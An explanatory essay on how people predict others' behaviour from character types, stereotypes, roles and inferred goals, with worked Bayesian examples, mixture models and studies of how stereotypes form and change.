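# How people predict behaviour from character types and stereotypes

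## What predicting a person from partial evidence involves

People often have to predict what someone will do from a few facts about them. Suppose a colleague misses a deadline and does not apologise, and you must guess whether she will help you move house on Saturday. The missed deadline has no direct bearing on the move, so you need some idea about her, or about her week, that is relevant to both. Psychologists, economists and philosophers disagree about what that idea usually is. One proposal is that people have a set of character types, judge which types match the facts, and predict what a person of those types would do. Another is that they work out what the person wants, what she believes and what drawbacks each option has for her.

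### What an observer might infer

You might predict what a person will do from a group she belongs to, such as salespeople. A stereotype is an observer's belief about how traits and behaviours are distributed among the members of a social group. Gershman and Cikara (2022), in *Structure learning principles of stereotype change*, write it as a conditional probability, P(x | group), where x is a person's list of traits, including behaviour, clothes and choice of neighbourhood. The distribution the observer believes in may be quite different from the real one. It also has a spread, so someone who believes that men tend to be taller than women will guess 5'9" rather than 5'2" for a man she has never met, but won't be astonished if he is short.

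A trait is a lasting disposition that an observer attributes to a person, such as generosity or carelessness. Westra notes in *Stereotypes, Theory of Mind, and the Action-Prediction Hierarchy* that we would not call someone honest if they told the truth only now and then. Situationists in the debate about character dispute that people really have such steady dispositions, but prediction depends first on observers believing that they do.

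A character type is an observer's idea of a kind of person, from which the observer can predict many behaviours at once. In *Thinking About People*, the psychologists Anderson and Sedikides (1991) used the name "person types" for sets of traits that people believe go together. They thought a type was more than a set of stored correlations between traits, such as expecting an outgoing person to be less likely to be shy. They also thought it was more than a position on a few broad dimensions, such as how likeable and how forceful a person is, from which people fill in missing traits using whatever lies nearby. Their examples include the stereotype of the businessman as a good citizen who is also ruthless, two traits that people do not otherwise put together.

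In their test, 197 undergraduates each rated two people they had met on 108 traits, and a cluster analysis of the ratings picked out the traits that went together. New participants then read the core traits of a cluster and judged how well two further traits belonged with them. One was the cluster's weakest member, and the other came from outside the cluster but was closer to the core, both in correlation and in distance on the dimensions. Under either of the simpler ideas, the outside trait should have seemed to belong better. The results supported types instead. In a separate pair of experiments, Sedikides and Anderson found that people also see the traits within a type as causing one another, which may be why a type seems more like a person than a list of adjectives does.

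Character types and stereotypes overlap, and Anderson and Sedikides treat some stereotypes as the most extreme person types. An observer who uses a stereotype starts from a person's social group, whereas a character type such as "the brilliant one who is always late" need not be tied to any particular group.

A role is a position, such as cashier or doctor, that carries rule-like expectations about what its occupant will do. Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025), in *The Institutional Stance*, argue that people have a system for reasoning about roles alongside the one they use for reasoning about other people's minds. *Roles guide rapid inferences about agent knowledge and behavior*, by Baker, Dunham and Jara-Ettinger, gives the example of someone in a hotel lobby who remarks that your room has no clean towels left. If she wears a housekeeper's badge, you ask her for some, but if she is another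 guest, you wonder how she knows.

The same researchers timed 300 people as they read short scenes phrase by phrase. In one scene, the cashier in a shop takes either your money or your gum from the counter. Across the scenes, people read the final phrase about 390 milliseconds faster when the person did what their role calls for. Roles also affected memory. When someone outside the role did the job (your friend took the money, for instance), 70% of readers later recalled correctly who had done it, compared with 91% when the person whose job it was did it. You can use your colleague's role to predict what they will do about the report, but not what they will do on Saturday.

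Finally, you might infer a goal, which is an outcome the person wants, or a belief, which is something she takes to be true. Perhaps she wants to finish a job for a bigger client first, or thinks your manager moved the deadline to Monday. Westra distinguishes goals and beliefs from traits such as carelessness, which we expect to change less easily. A desire for coffee ends when you drink the coffee, and someone who thinks New York City is the state capital will change her mind once you tell her it's Albany.

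Which of these an observer uses seems to depend on who is involved. According to *The personality of familiar and significant people* (2001), as people get to know someone, they infer relatively more goals and ways of seeing a situation and fewer broad traits such as "friendly" or "aggressive". How much the person matters to them affects the size of that shift. So you may well see a new colleague as a type of person but think about an old friend in terms of what she wants this week.

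Sometimes a prediction depends on a relationship, and facts about the person alone are not enough. In one experiment in *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, infants of 14 to 15 months expected a character who had helped another to go on helping that same character. In the other, a new character needed help. Infants tend to look longer at what they did not expect, but they looked about equally long whether the former helper or the former hinderer helped the newcomer (19.6 and 19.4 seconds on average). A null result from 52 infants is weak evidence alone, but the difference between the two experiments was statistically significant. The infants seem to have inferred that the helper cared about a particular character, not that the helper was nice in general.

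Adults make similar adjustments. In *Expectations of Reciprocal Generosity Are Specific to Equal Relationships*, participants read about one generous act between two people and judged who would be generous next. When the description didn't mention the relationship, they thought the giver and the receiver about equally likely. When it called the relationship "symmetric", they thought the receiver slightly more likely (average ratings of 4.75 against 4.49). If you helped your colleague move last year, that may be better evidence of what they will do on Saturday than the deadline is.

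### Base rate, fit and Bayes' rule

You cannot observe a trait, a type or a goal directly, so each is a hypothesis, and the same arithmetic applies to all three. The base rate is how common a category or behaviour is in the population, such as the share of your colleagues who are careless. The fit of a hypothesis, which statisticians call its likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Here that means how often careless people miss deadlines without apologising. The posterior is how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence.

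Fit and posterior are easy to confuse because their descriptions use the same words in a different order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example from American mortality figures. Of the people who died in 2000, 57% were 75 or older, but about 8% of people 75 or older died that year.

Bayes' rule connects the two quantities, and its simplest form uses odds. The odds of one hypothesis against another are the probability of the first divided by the probability of the second. Then:

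posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, for a hypothesis H, a rival H* and evidence E,

P(H | E) / P(H* | E) = [P(H) / P(H*)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | H*)]

The prior odds are the odds before you see the evidence, and they come from the base rates if you have nothing else to go on. The likelihood ratio is the fit of one hypothesis divided by the fit of its rival. The rival can be "H is false" or some other specific hypothesis, so you can weigh "careless" against "overworked" without listing everything she might be. If you get more evidence later, the posterior odds from the first round become the prior odds for the second.

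The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* gives the example of a drug test in a large population where 3% of people use heroin. The test is positive for 95% of users and 10% of non-users. Joe, a randomly chosen member of this population, tests positive.

- The prior odds that Joe is a user are 3 to 97.
- The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5.
- The posterior odds are 3 × 9.5 to 97, or 28.5 to 97, which is a probability of 28.5 / 125.5, about 0.23.

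Counting people gives the same answer. Of 10,000 people, 300 are users, and 285 of them test positive. Of the 9,700 non-users, 970 also test positive. Users therefore account for 285 of the 1,255 positive results, or about 23%.

So Joe is now more than seven times as likely to be a user as a random person from the population, but he probably still isn't one. The likelihood ratio would also be 9.5 in a clinic where half the patients used heroin, but a patient there who tested positive would have about a 90% chance of being a user. Someone who treats Joe's result as near proof has used the likelihood ratio and ignored the prior odds of 3 to 97. Giving base rates less weight than Bayes' rule requires is called base-rate neglect. One explanation for it is that people judge by representativeness, meaning how closely a case resembles the category they have in mind.

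Likewise, the colleague's missed deadline is evidence of carelessness only to the extent that careless people miss deadlines silently more often than other people do. If overworked, conscientious people do it just as often, the likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses is 1 and the odds don't change, however well the episode matches your picture of a careless person.

A laboratory can measure how often its test is wrong, and a survey can estimate how many people use heroin. But when you judge whether a colleague is careless, you have no such figures. You have to think of the hypotheses yourself, then estimate their base rates and how well each one fits the evidence.

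### Why one act settles so little

The problem is underdetermined, meaning the evidence fits many answers. Your colleague may be careless, or resentful of this particular project. She may have a sick child, or have apologised to your manager and assumed that was enough. Westra gives the example of a stranger's smile on the subway, which could come from recognition, flirtation, a daydream or politeness.

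Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) argue in *Inferring Hidden Motives* that even a simple choice does not reveal its motive. They use a version of the dictator game in which one player chooses between two options for how much money each player gets, and the other player has no say. Someone can pick the same option out of generosity, guilt, a wish to come out ahead, or indifference.

Suppose someone chooses "4 for me, 4 for you" over "5 for me, 2 for you". She may care how much you get, or she may dislike being ahead of you. A second choice, between "4 for me, 4 for you" and "4 for me, 5 for you", can help show which: if she simply wants you to have more, she should take the second option, and if she dislikes gaps, she should stay with the first. Some choices can't separate these motives. Stanley and colleagues note that in the standard game, where the chooser divides a fixed sum, giving more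 to the other player also narrows the gap, so both motives produce the same behaviour.

Baker, Sharma and colleagues (2025) observe in *People use mixed strategies to make efficient but structured inferences about agents* that when someone acts in a role, her behaviour could come from personal preference, the demands of the role, or a mixture of the two. A volunteer on a building site who paints walls all morning may be dedicated to the cause, or may just like painting.

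When an act is ambiguous, observers very often interpret it using what they already believe. In a study by Sagar and Schofield that Westra describes, sixth-graders judged identical ambiguous acts, such as one pupil bumping into another in a hallway, as meaner and more threatening when the pupil who did them was Black. Even a good observer needs some prior expectations, Gershman and Cikara explain, because the available data are usually too thin to determine all of a person's unobserved traits. Any observer who makes accurate guesses must therefore favour some answers in advance, which reduces error on average but guarantees systematic errors in particular cases. So a wrong guess about one person does not show that the observer reasoned badly, but this does not excuse the expectation, which may be false about the group.

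### Two families of explanation

Accounts of how people do this fall into two broad families. In the first, people predict from character types. The observer assigns a probability to each of several kinds of person, updates those probabilities as evidence comes in, and expects whatever the likelier kinds would do. The type links the evidence to the prediction. If your colleague now seems like the self-absorbed type, you can guess what she will do on Saturday and whether she will cover your shift in March.

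In the second family, people infer goals, beliefs and costs. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues propose in *The naïve utility calculus* that, from a young age, humans assume others choose goals and actions to get the most reward relative to the cost they expect. An observer can then reason backwards from an action to the wants and beliefs that would make it sensible, which cognitive scientists call inverse planning. From the missed deadline you might infer that the report mattered little to her, or that her week was exhausting. To predict what she will do on Saturday, you would also ask whether she likes you, has a bad back, or knows that you are moving.

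The families also tend to differ in whether they describe people by kind or by degree. A character-type model sorts the colleague into one of several kinds, perhaps with some doubt about which. Stanley and colleagues represent another person's motives as positions on continuous scales, such as how much weight she puts on her own payoff and how much on someone else's. The division isn't strict, since a modeller could infer goals from a short list of discrete options.

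Stereotypes can also work together with judgments about what a person believes and wants. Some philosophers, the "folk-psychological pluralists", hold that stereotypes give people a separate way to predict behaviour, without considering mental states. For example, you might expect a police officer in a donut shop to eat donuts without thinking about what the officer wants. Westra disagrees, because stereotypes also change which intentions and beliefs people attribute to someone. He puts traits at the top of a hierarchy, where they shape an observer's expectations about the person's beliefs and desires, which then shape expectations about what she will do. If you already think your colleague is considerate, you will probably look first for an innocent reason for the late report, such as a message that never reached her.

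## The character-type model, step by step

The character-type model can be written as a formula. You take the chance of the behaviour for a person of each type and average those chances, giving more weight to the more probable types:

P(behaviour | evidence, situation) = sum over types of [ P(type | evidence) × P(behaviour | type, situation) ]

Statisticians call a weighted average of this kind a mixture.

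The evidence is whatever you have learned about her, such as the missed deadline. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, P(type | evidence). You multiply each type's base rate by its fit, then divide by the sum of these products over all the types so that the probabilities add up to 1. This assumes that everyone belongs to exactly one type on your list.

P(behaviour | type, situation) is the probability of the behaviour for a person of that type in the circumstances she will face. On Saturday these include how far away you live, how many stairs there are and who else is coming. The probability depends on the situation as well as the type, since someone who would gladly carry boxes for an hour may not want to give up a weekend.

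### The colleague in numbers

Suppose you think your colleagues come in three types. A helper enjoys being useful, a strategist helps when she expects something in return, and a free-rider lets others do the work. The base rates and chances in this example are only illustrative.

| Type | Base rate | Chance of missing the deadline without apologising | Base rate × chance | Probability after the missed deadline | Chance of helping on Saturday |
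|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | .6 | .1 | .06 | .27 | .8 |
| Strategist | .3 | .3 | .09 | .41 | .3 |
| Free-rider | .1 | .7 | .07 | .32 | .1 |

Before the missed deadline, the probability that she will help is .6 × .8 + .3 × .3 + .1 × .1 = .58. Afterwards it is .27 × .8 + .41 × .3 + .32 × .1 = .37. The missed deadline therefore changes the better bet from helping to not helping.

A colleague who misses a deadline and says nothing is more likely to be a strategist than a free-rider. Seven in ten free-riders would do this, a far higher share than for any other type, but only one colleague in ten is a free-rider. The model gives a 37% chance that she will help, though no type helps at that rate. Because her type is uncertain, the prediction averages over one type that probably would help and others that probably wouldn't.

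The situation can change the prediction without changing your opinion of her. If your manager is coming on Saturday too, a strategist has more to gain by helping. If that raises the strategist's chance of helping from .3 to .7, the prediction rises from .37 to .54.

### The type has to carry all the information

You use the missed deadline only once, to judge her type. Under the general rules of probability, you would then ask how a person of each type *who had also missed this deadline* would behave on Saturday. The character-type model leaves out the missed deadline at this step because it assumes that the type "screens off" the evidence, meaning that if you knew her type for certain, the missed deadline wouldn't help you predict her behaviour on Saturday.

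This makes the model easy to use, because you can forget the details of what she did and use only your opinion of her to make predictions about Saturday, a shift in March or anything else. But the assumption is often false. Perhaps helpers rarely miss deadlines unless they are exhausted, and an exhausted helper would carry boxes only half the time. Then .5 should replace .8 for a helper who has just missed a deadline, and the prediction falls from .37 to .29. You could fix this by splitting helpers into rested and exhausted ones. But exhaustion is a temporary state, not a kind of person, and if you split the other two types as well, you have to consider six combinations.

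The online essay *Think in Terms of Actions, not Attributes* makes a similar objection. It argues that we stop asking what Bob would do and ask what "a reliable person" would do. It recommends predicting directly from past actions, choosing ones as close as possible to the behaviour in question. People would count both returning books quickly and being on time for a meeting as reliability, but Bob won't necessarily do one because he does the other. For your colleague, you would ask whether she has ever helped anyone move. Readers replied that this takes much more effort, and with a stranger you may have no relevant past action to go on.

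People's own character types may not screen off evidence either. Sedikides and Anderson found that people see the traits within a type as causing one another. Someone who thinks free-riders are unreliable *because* they are lazy will presumably expect an especially lazy free-rider to be especially unreliable. So even when she is sure that a person is a free-rider, evidence of how lazy he is can still change her prediction.

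The formula also assumes that the situation gives you no information about the person's type. That is reasonable if you asked everyone in the office to help. But if your colleague put her name on a sign-up sheet, you have already learned something about her type.

### Where errors can come from

Someone who carried out every step of the formula would not neglect base rates or make the conjunction error (judging "A and B" more probable than "A" alone), so thinking in types does not by itself explain these errors. She would use the base rates when she worked out P(type | evidence). A person of any given type can't be more likely to help *and* bring sandwiches than to help, so the same is true of the average across types, whatever weights she puts on them.

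Her predictions would also agree with one another. In the example, 22% of colleagues would miss the deadline without apologising, which is the sum of the products in the table. For the other 78%, the same calculation gives a .64 chance of helping. The average of .37 and .64, weighted by those percentages, is the original .58. Someone who always kept only the type that fits the evidence best would predict .10 after a silently missed deadline and .80 otherwise. Those predictions average about .65, which is too high overall, even though the prediction for people who silently missed the deadline is much too low.

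None of this makes the full model accurate. If you believe that 40% of your colleagues are free-riders when 10% are, you will misjudge a lot of people without breaking any rule of probability. But an observer with reasonable beliefs who still makes systematic errors must be shortening or distorting some step. There are several candidates:

- You might drop the base rates. If you treat the three types as equally common, the prediction is .22 instead of .37. People may also give base rates some weight but too little. Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, note that in earlier research people tended to underweight the fit as well as the base rates, though this varied with the person and the situation.
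- You might keep only the most probable type. Here that is the strategist, so you would predict .30. The error is small in this case, but the method is unstable. If strategists missed deadlines 20% of the time and not 30%, free-riders would narrowly become the most probable type and your prediction would drop to .10. The full calculation would barely change, from .37 to .38.
- You might mistake fit for probability. A free-rider has a .7 chance of missing the deadline, and you could misread this as a .7 chance that your colleague is a free-rider, when the right figure is .32. If you then treat her simply as a free-rider, you predict .10.
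- You might think too readily of diagnostic types, meaning the ones that the evidence makes much more probable than they were. The missed deadline makes "free-rider" about three times as probable as before. If that brings free-riders to mind so easily that you give them double the weight they deserve, you predict .31.
- You might ignore the situation. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) give the example of a museum visitor who puts $5 in a donation jar, possibly while a stern guard is watching. Researchers have argued since the 1960s that observers put too much of such behaviour down to the person and too little to outside pressure. You could make this mistake about Saturday, by forgetting that your manager will be there. You could also make it about the evidence. If the office network was down all week, everybody missed the deadline, and your prediction should have stayed at .58.
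- You might have a poor stock of types. You can't give any probability to a type you have never thought of, however much evidence turns up for it. *Predictable Identities*, a series of blog posts from 2019, includes the argument that trouble comes from having too few stereotypes, not too many. Someone with a single stereotype for Jewish people will predict worse than someone who distinguishes Hasidic Jews from secular Israelis and liberal American atheists.

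You can't tell from a single prediction which of these has happened. Someone who says .3 may have considered only the strategist, or may have averaged all three types with too much weight on free-riders. An experimenter could separate the two by varying the numbers. If she tells people that free-riders are rarer than they thought, those who ignore base rates won't change their answer. If she makes helpers a little more generous, those who are thinking only about strategists won't change theirs.

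A rough model may still be worth using. The essay *Rounding Someone Off* compares a detailed model of a person, like the one you have of a close friend, with a rough stereotype plus a few traits and sore spots. According to the essay, the stereotype is almost certainly less accurate, but it takes so much less effort that it doesn't need to succeed as often. In the example, someone who keeps only the strategist is off by .07, which may not matter much if they just need to know how many pizzas to order.

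### Where the proposal comes from

The character-type model does not seem to have a single founding text, but the idea of sorting people into types is very old. Saucier (2003), in *Factor Structure of English-Language Personality Type-Nouns*, starts from Theophrastus, a pupil of Aristotle whom scholars credit with a catalogue of 30 characters, including the flatterer and the grumbler. Saucier calls such words type-nouns and distinguishes them from nouns for roles. We can say "the hard-working student", because a student can have almost any personality, but "the hard-working flirt" sounds odd.

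Saucier also describes research he did with Pearce in which people judged the same attribute harder to change when it was expressed as a type-noun ("cynic") than as an adjective ("cynical"). So people may expect more consistent behaviour from someone they have put in a category than from someone they have only described as having a trait.

The modern psychological version began with prototypes, which are idealised typical members of a category. Cantor and Mischel applied the idea to people in 1977. As Anderson and Sedikides describe the study, participants rated how closely many traits related to "extravert" and "introvert", and the traits with high ratings made up each prototype. Schneider and Blankmeyer, in *Prototype salience and implicit personality theories*, then reasoned that a prototype should strengthen the links people see between traits. They had 45 undergraduates rate how far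 extraverted or introverted traits and behaviours implied one another in a person described as an extravert, as an introvert, or without either label. The researchers expected the relevant label to strengthen these links, and reported that the results for extraversion agreed with this.

People can also learn new prototypes. Mayer and Bower (1986) found in *Learning and memory for personality prototypes* that people learned a prototype faster when its traits were all good or all bad than when they were an arbitrary mix.

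A prototype of an extravert lets you judge how well a person matches the type, which is roughly the fit in the formula, but it doesn't include how common extraverts are. So if people only compare a person with a prototype, you would expect them to neglect base rates.

Philosophers have proposed a broader theory, called person model theory, in which we store what we know about people as person models. These are bundles of features we remember as belonging to one person or to a kind of person. Implicit person models guide quick reactions to a face, a voice or a way of moving. For example, you might see someone on campus who dresses like a law student and start treating him as rich without thinking about it. You can put explicit person models into words, and they can include stories and whole biographies. The theory covers both friends and strangers, since you can have a person model of your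 mother as well as one of managers in general. It doesn't include a formula for combining several models when you aren't sure which one applies.

Psychologists now use the same phrase for something closer to the mixture. *Examining the Structure, Dynamics, and Developmental Trajectory of Person Models* (Kim, 2023) describes observers who infer a person's mental states and traits from her behaviour, store the result, and use it to predict what she will do next. Each model is of one individual, so observers can revise it as they get to know her instead of swapping one ready-made type for another.

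*Mental inference*, by Burger and Jara-Ettinger, comes closer to the mathematics. Participants watched short videos of moving shapes and inferred what the "agent" in each one could represent in its mind. The paper's computational model treats this as a Bayesian choice between several hypotheses about what kind of mind the agent has. People could make accurate inferences from just a few seconds of video. But the hypotheses are about types of mind, such as a baby's or a pet's, and not types of personality. The model is closely related to inverse planning.

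### Evidence that people use types

Anderson and Sedikides provide some of the most careful evidence that types matter in addition to traits. The 28 students in their belonging test rated the weakest trait in a cluster 7.26 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.45 for traits outside it. Before seeing any of these traits, the students had written a short description of the person they imagined. The weakest trait appeared in 22% of these descriptions, compared with 8% for the outside traits.

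The students' probability estimates are the most direct evidence on the character-type model. Students estimated what percentage of adults with the core traits would also have an additional trait, and gave 24.6% when it was the cluster's weakest member and 22.0% when it was outside the cluster. The 2.6-point difference was statistically reliable and in the predicted direction, but small. Types affected what came to mind more than what people thought was probable.

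Anderson and Sedikides wrote that people may store both types and dimensions in memory, and that they had not conclusively shown that people think in types. They also suggested reasons, besides causal links, why the traits in a type might hang together. People may believe that unusually many individuals have that combination of traits. This is close to the mixture picture, in which each type is a cluster with its own base rate. Or a type may just be a particular person they remember.

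In 1987, Andersen and Klatzky (not the Anderson who worked with Sedikides) compared trait categories such as "extravert" with social stereotypes and found that the stereotypes had richer associations. Their distinction helps with a problem in Anderson and Sedikides' method, which can't detect a type that mixes good and bad traits, such as "caring" and "interfering", as stereotypes often do. Across many people, those traits occur together less often than chance would predict, so a cluster analysis separates them early.

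In a brain-imaging study by Hassabis and colleagues (2013), participants learned about four characters, each with a different combination of high or low agreeableness and high or low extraversion, and then predicted what each would do. The researchers could reliably tell which character a participant was imagining from activity in an area at the front of the brain. They proposed that this area assembles and updates models of personalities. But participants could have made their predictions by remembering each character's two trait levels, without using the idea of a type.

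The study that applies the mixture idea most literally uses the video game Minecraft, where players can build, fight monsters or wreck what other people have built. In preparation for it, Cappiello (2025), in *How Minecraft can expose the flaws in personality tests*, interviewed six players. They had clear ideas about types of player, and expected "builders", for example, to be organised, attentive to detail and interested in how things look. But all six said that no single behaviour could determine someone's type. Making 100 signs doesn't show that a player is organised. She may be creative if she builds a sofa out of them, or chaotic if she stacks them in a tower with incoherent labels. In terms of the formula, making signs fits several types about equally well until you know the context.

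Cappiello, Catmur and colleagues (2025), in *Who am I playing with?*, asked participants about their beliefs concerning player types and personality dimensions, and had them judge which type other players were. Participants' ratings of a player on two personality dimensions predicted the type they chose, and the effect of each rating depended on the other. The researchers also compared three finite mixture models, which treat each case as coming from one of a fixed number of groups, each with its own probability distribution. They built participants' stated beliefs into the models as probability distributions to test how well those beliefs explain participants' judgments.

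They compared the models in several ways, including how well each predicted new data and how closely its sorting of players matched the participants'. The proceedings printed only an abstract, which doesn't report which of the three did best or how well any of them did. So the study is more useful as a method for testing the character-type model than as evidence for it.

Even a very good fit would leave several questions open. The participants had to choose a type, so the study can't show that they would have thought in types without being asked to. All three candidate models were mixtures, so a good fit for one wouldn't rule out a model without types. For instance, people could produce the same interaction between the two ratings by placing each player on two continuous scales and then picking the label for that region. The judgments were also about a player's type, and someone could sort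 players exactly as a mixture model does but predict a player's next move in some other way, such as by working out what the player is trying to build.

Averages can also mislead researchers. Suppose 100 people hear about your colleague's missed deadline, and each settles on a single type. If 27 decide she is a helper, 41 a strategist and 32 a free-rider, their average prediction for Saturday is .37, exactly what the full formula gives, although none of them used it. Researchers therefore need to look at each person's answer. People who use the whole mixture should give answers near .37, whereas people who keep one type should say .8, .3 or .1.

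## Where character types come from and why stereotypes exaggerate

The character-type model needs a set of types before it can predict anything. When you start a new job, you have to work out these types yourself as you meet people one at a time. Gershman and Cikara treat this as a statistical problem in which you work out who belongs to a group at the same time as you form your stereotype of it.

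The groups don't need names. Gershman and Cikara give the example of campus security officers guessing who is a student, professor, staff member or unauthorised visitor without seeing any labels. A group that an observer forms this way is very close to a character type.

### Sorting people who have no labels

The model starts from an assumption about how likely a new person is to belong to a group you already know. Statisticians call it the Chinese restaurant process, after an imaginary restaurant with endless tables, where newcomers tend to sit where many people are sitting already. Before you learn anything about the nth person you meet:

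P(she belongs to existing group k) = (number of people in group k) / (n − 1 + α)

P(she starts a new group) = α / (n − 1 + α)

The number α sets how readily you create new groups. If it is 0, you put everyone in one group, and if it is very large, you give almost everyone a group of their own.

Suppose α is 1 and you have met five people at your new office. Ana, Ben and Carla are quiet and helpful, while Dev and Emma are easygoing and always late. Before Fay, the sixth, does anything, the chance that she belongs with Ana's group is 3/6, with Dev's group 2/6, and with neither 1/6. Then she interrupts everybody at her first meeting. This behaviour fits a new group best, because you know nothing about that group and it could contain any sort of person.

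| Group | Probability before the meeting | Chance of interrupting everybody | Product | Probability after the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Carla | .50 | .02 | .010 | .13 |
| Dev, Emma | .33 | .05 | .017 | .22 |
| A new group | .17 | .30 | .050 | .65 |

Fay is probably a type you haven't met. If α were 0.2, the probability of a new type would be only .27, and your best guess would be that she is the same type as Dev and Emma (.45). Unlike the basic character-type model, this process always assigns some probability to a type you have never thought of.

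The process tends to produce a small number of groups, and that number grows slowly as you meet more people. With α at 1, you would expect about 3.6 groups after meeting 20 people and 5.9 after meeting 200. But you can't assign each person to a group permanently, because later people can change your mind about earlier ones. If Gus also interrupts everybody, Fay's group becomes more believable. A perfect reasoner would therefore compare every possible way of grouping everyone, and there are already 203 ways to group six people. Gershman and Cikara compared a few plausible groupings, which they picked by hand for each simulation, and they didn't fit the model's settings to data. So their simulations can show that the model produces the right kind of pattern, but not that the amounts are right.

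### What small samples do

Once you have groups, you have to estimate what their members are like, often from very few people. In the model, the estimate for a group is a compromise between what you have seen and what you expected beforehand:

estimate = w × observed average + (1 − w) × expected average

The weight w gets closer to 1 as you meet more members of a group. Suppose you rate behaviour on a scale where you expect 0 from strangers, and the people you have met in each of two departments average 0.5. With one plausible choice of settings, w is N / (N + 1) for a department where you have met N people. You would then rate a department where you know 20 people at 0.48 and one where you know four at 0.40, even though you have seen equally good behaviour from both. Psychologists call this an illusory correlation, and it can make people link minorities with bad behaviour. This explanation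 works only if you expect worse behaviour than you then observe, and Gershman and Cikara note that experimenters rarely measure those expectations.

Small samples also make groups look too uniform. Under the model, someone who knows four people in a group estimates its variance, a measure of spread, at about two thirds of the variance among those four. For someone who knows 20 people, the estimate is about nine tenths of the variance among those 20. People usually know more members of their own groups, which could be why outsiders seem "all alike". When a person's own group is the smaller one, it seems more uniform than the other group, as the model predicts.

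### What happens to exceptions

Suppose you think salespeople are outgoing, and then you meet Hal, a very shy salesperson. You could count him as an ordinary salesperson and start to think of salespeople as a little less outgoing, or you could decide that he isn't a proper salesperson and leave your stereotype alone. Psychologists call the second response subtyping.

In Gershman and Cikara's model, people subtype someone, or put him in a separate group, when that group explains his traits better than the existing one does. This accounts for the well-known finding that stereotypes change more when unexpected traits are spread across several members than when one member has them all. A member with one unexpected trait still fits the group reasonably well, but a member with several looks like an outlier and is more likely to be subtyped. The difference is smaller when the group already seems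 varied, because almost anyone can fit into it.

The model also explains why irrelevant details can protect a stereotype. Kunda and Oleson told participants about an introverted lawyer. Those who also learned the size of the lawyer's firm, which other people had judged to have nothing to do with introversion, changed their view of lawyers less. In the model, any detail that makes a person stand out lowers the probability that they belong to the group. Kunda and Oleson also found that a moderate exception can change a stereotype more than an extreme one, and the model explains this the same way. A moderately shy salesperson moves the average more than a slightly shy one, who differs little from it, or an extremely shy one, who is no longer counted as part of the group.

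Several studies found that busy or distracted people subtyped less, so their stereotypes changed more. Gershman and Cikara's explanation is that keeping track of extra groups takes effort, so being distracted amounts to lowering α.

Subgrouping is a middle course, in which you treat shy salespeople as a kind of salesperson. In the model, groups then form a tree, with shy salespeople under salespeople and salespeople under people in general. Members of the smaller group share most of the larger group's traits, and they still affect its stereotype, though less than if you had counted them as ordinary members. The model predicts that observers will absorb small exceptions, make a subgroup for moderate ones and subtype large ones.

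### Testing the account

When Gershman and Cikara proposed the nested groups, there was little direct evidence for them. They then ran seven experiments with Martinez, Krasner and other colleagues, reported in *Social Group Discovery, Structure, and Stereotype Updating*. Participants guessed whether each of several strangers agreed with a series of political statements, and learned the right answer after every guess. The first experiment had eight strangers and eight statements. Seven of the strangers nearly always agreed with one another. The eighth disagreed with them on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the statements, depending on the participant. Participants then rated how similar each pair of strangers was, and a clustering model used the ratings to estimate how many groups each participant saw.

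As disagreement increased, the average number of groups people saw rose from 1.61 to 1.66, 1.87, 2.12 and 2.40. Martinez and colleagues concluded that people put the odd one out in a subgroup at 25% disagreement and began to subtype him at about 50%. The results support subtyping well, and the later experiments repeated the pattern, though the change came at somewhat different points. The evidence for subgrouping is weaker, because people saw hardly more groups at 25% disagreement than when nobody disagreed. They did rate the eighth stranger as less similar to the rest, but you would also expect that if they saw him as an ordinary member with a couple of unusual opinions.

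The researchers also asked participants to guess the opinion of a new stranger and say how confident they were. They expected that as one member disagreed more with the rest of the group, confidence would fall at first, because he made the group harder to predict, and then recover once participants saw him as separate from the group. In most of the experiments this did not happen. Confidence tended to keep falling, even when participants learned that the strangers were all Democrats or all Republicans, and most of the trends were too weak to distinguish from chance. A larger experiment with 560 participants found a slight dip and recovery, but this was not statistically reliable either.

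Confidence did fall and recover in the last two experiments, where the participant was a member of the group. Participants gave their own opinions, and the percentage now set how many of the eight strangers disagreed with them. In the final experiment, confidence fell by about 19 points out of 100 as the share who disagreed went from none to half, then rose by about 29 points as it went from half to all. Martinez and colleagues think this pattern appeared because participants belonged to the group.

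But a simpler explanation is that people just count opinions, without forming any groups. If all eight strangers agree with you, or all eight disagree, they agree with one another, so a ninth is easy to predict. If half disagree, you can only guess, so counting would also make people least confident in the middle.

The researchers found a more promising sign after the fact. Participants rated the strangers in the majority as less alike when the odd one out disagreed moderately. In most of the experiments, they rated them as more alike again when he disagreed strongly. The majority's opinions were equally consistent throughout. The model predicts this pattern, but the rise in similarity ratings under strong disagreement wasn't always statistically significant, and it still needs testing in an experiment designed for the purpose.

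### How rare cases gain weight

Treating exceptions as separate types may protect your stereotype of the main group, but it can distort your impression of everyone together. Suppose 20 colleagues contribute to a leaving present. Sixteen give $10, and the other four give $0, $2, $4 and $6, so the average is $8.60. Now suppose you remember the sixteen as one type and each of the other four as a separate type, as if each unusual gift had its own hidden cause. If you forget how many people are in each type and average the five types, you get $4.40. If you vaguely remember the sizes, your estimate will fall between $4.40 and $8.60.

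People do seem to give too much weight to rare and varied behaviour when they estimate an average. When they watch a series of invented donors and then have to estimate the average gift without warning, they guess lower if the stingy donors are the rarer and more varied group than if the generous donors are, although the true average is the same. This happens even when the two kinds of donor are equally common and one kind's gifts vary more. People who update their estimate after every donor don't seem to show the bias, though only 22 people did the task that way. The bias may partly explain why one bad encounter can spoil your view of a whole department, since rude behaviour is often rarer and more varied than polite behaviour.

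### Why a distinctive type can represent a group

Even someone who knew exactly how traits were distributed in a group might misjudge it, because some types come to mind more easily than others. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, propose that people think first of the types that are most representative of the group. They define this as a ratio:

representativeness of type t for group G = P(t | G) / P(t | comparison group)

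This is a likelihood ratio, like the one for the drug test, so a type can be very representative of a group and still be rare in it. About 17% of Florida's residents are elderly, and the largest age bracket is 19 to 44. But Florida differs most from the rest of the United States in its share of people over 65, so the stereotypical Floridian is elderly. Likewise, red hair is part of the Irish stereotype, though only about 10% of Irish people have it.

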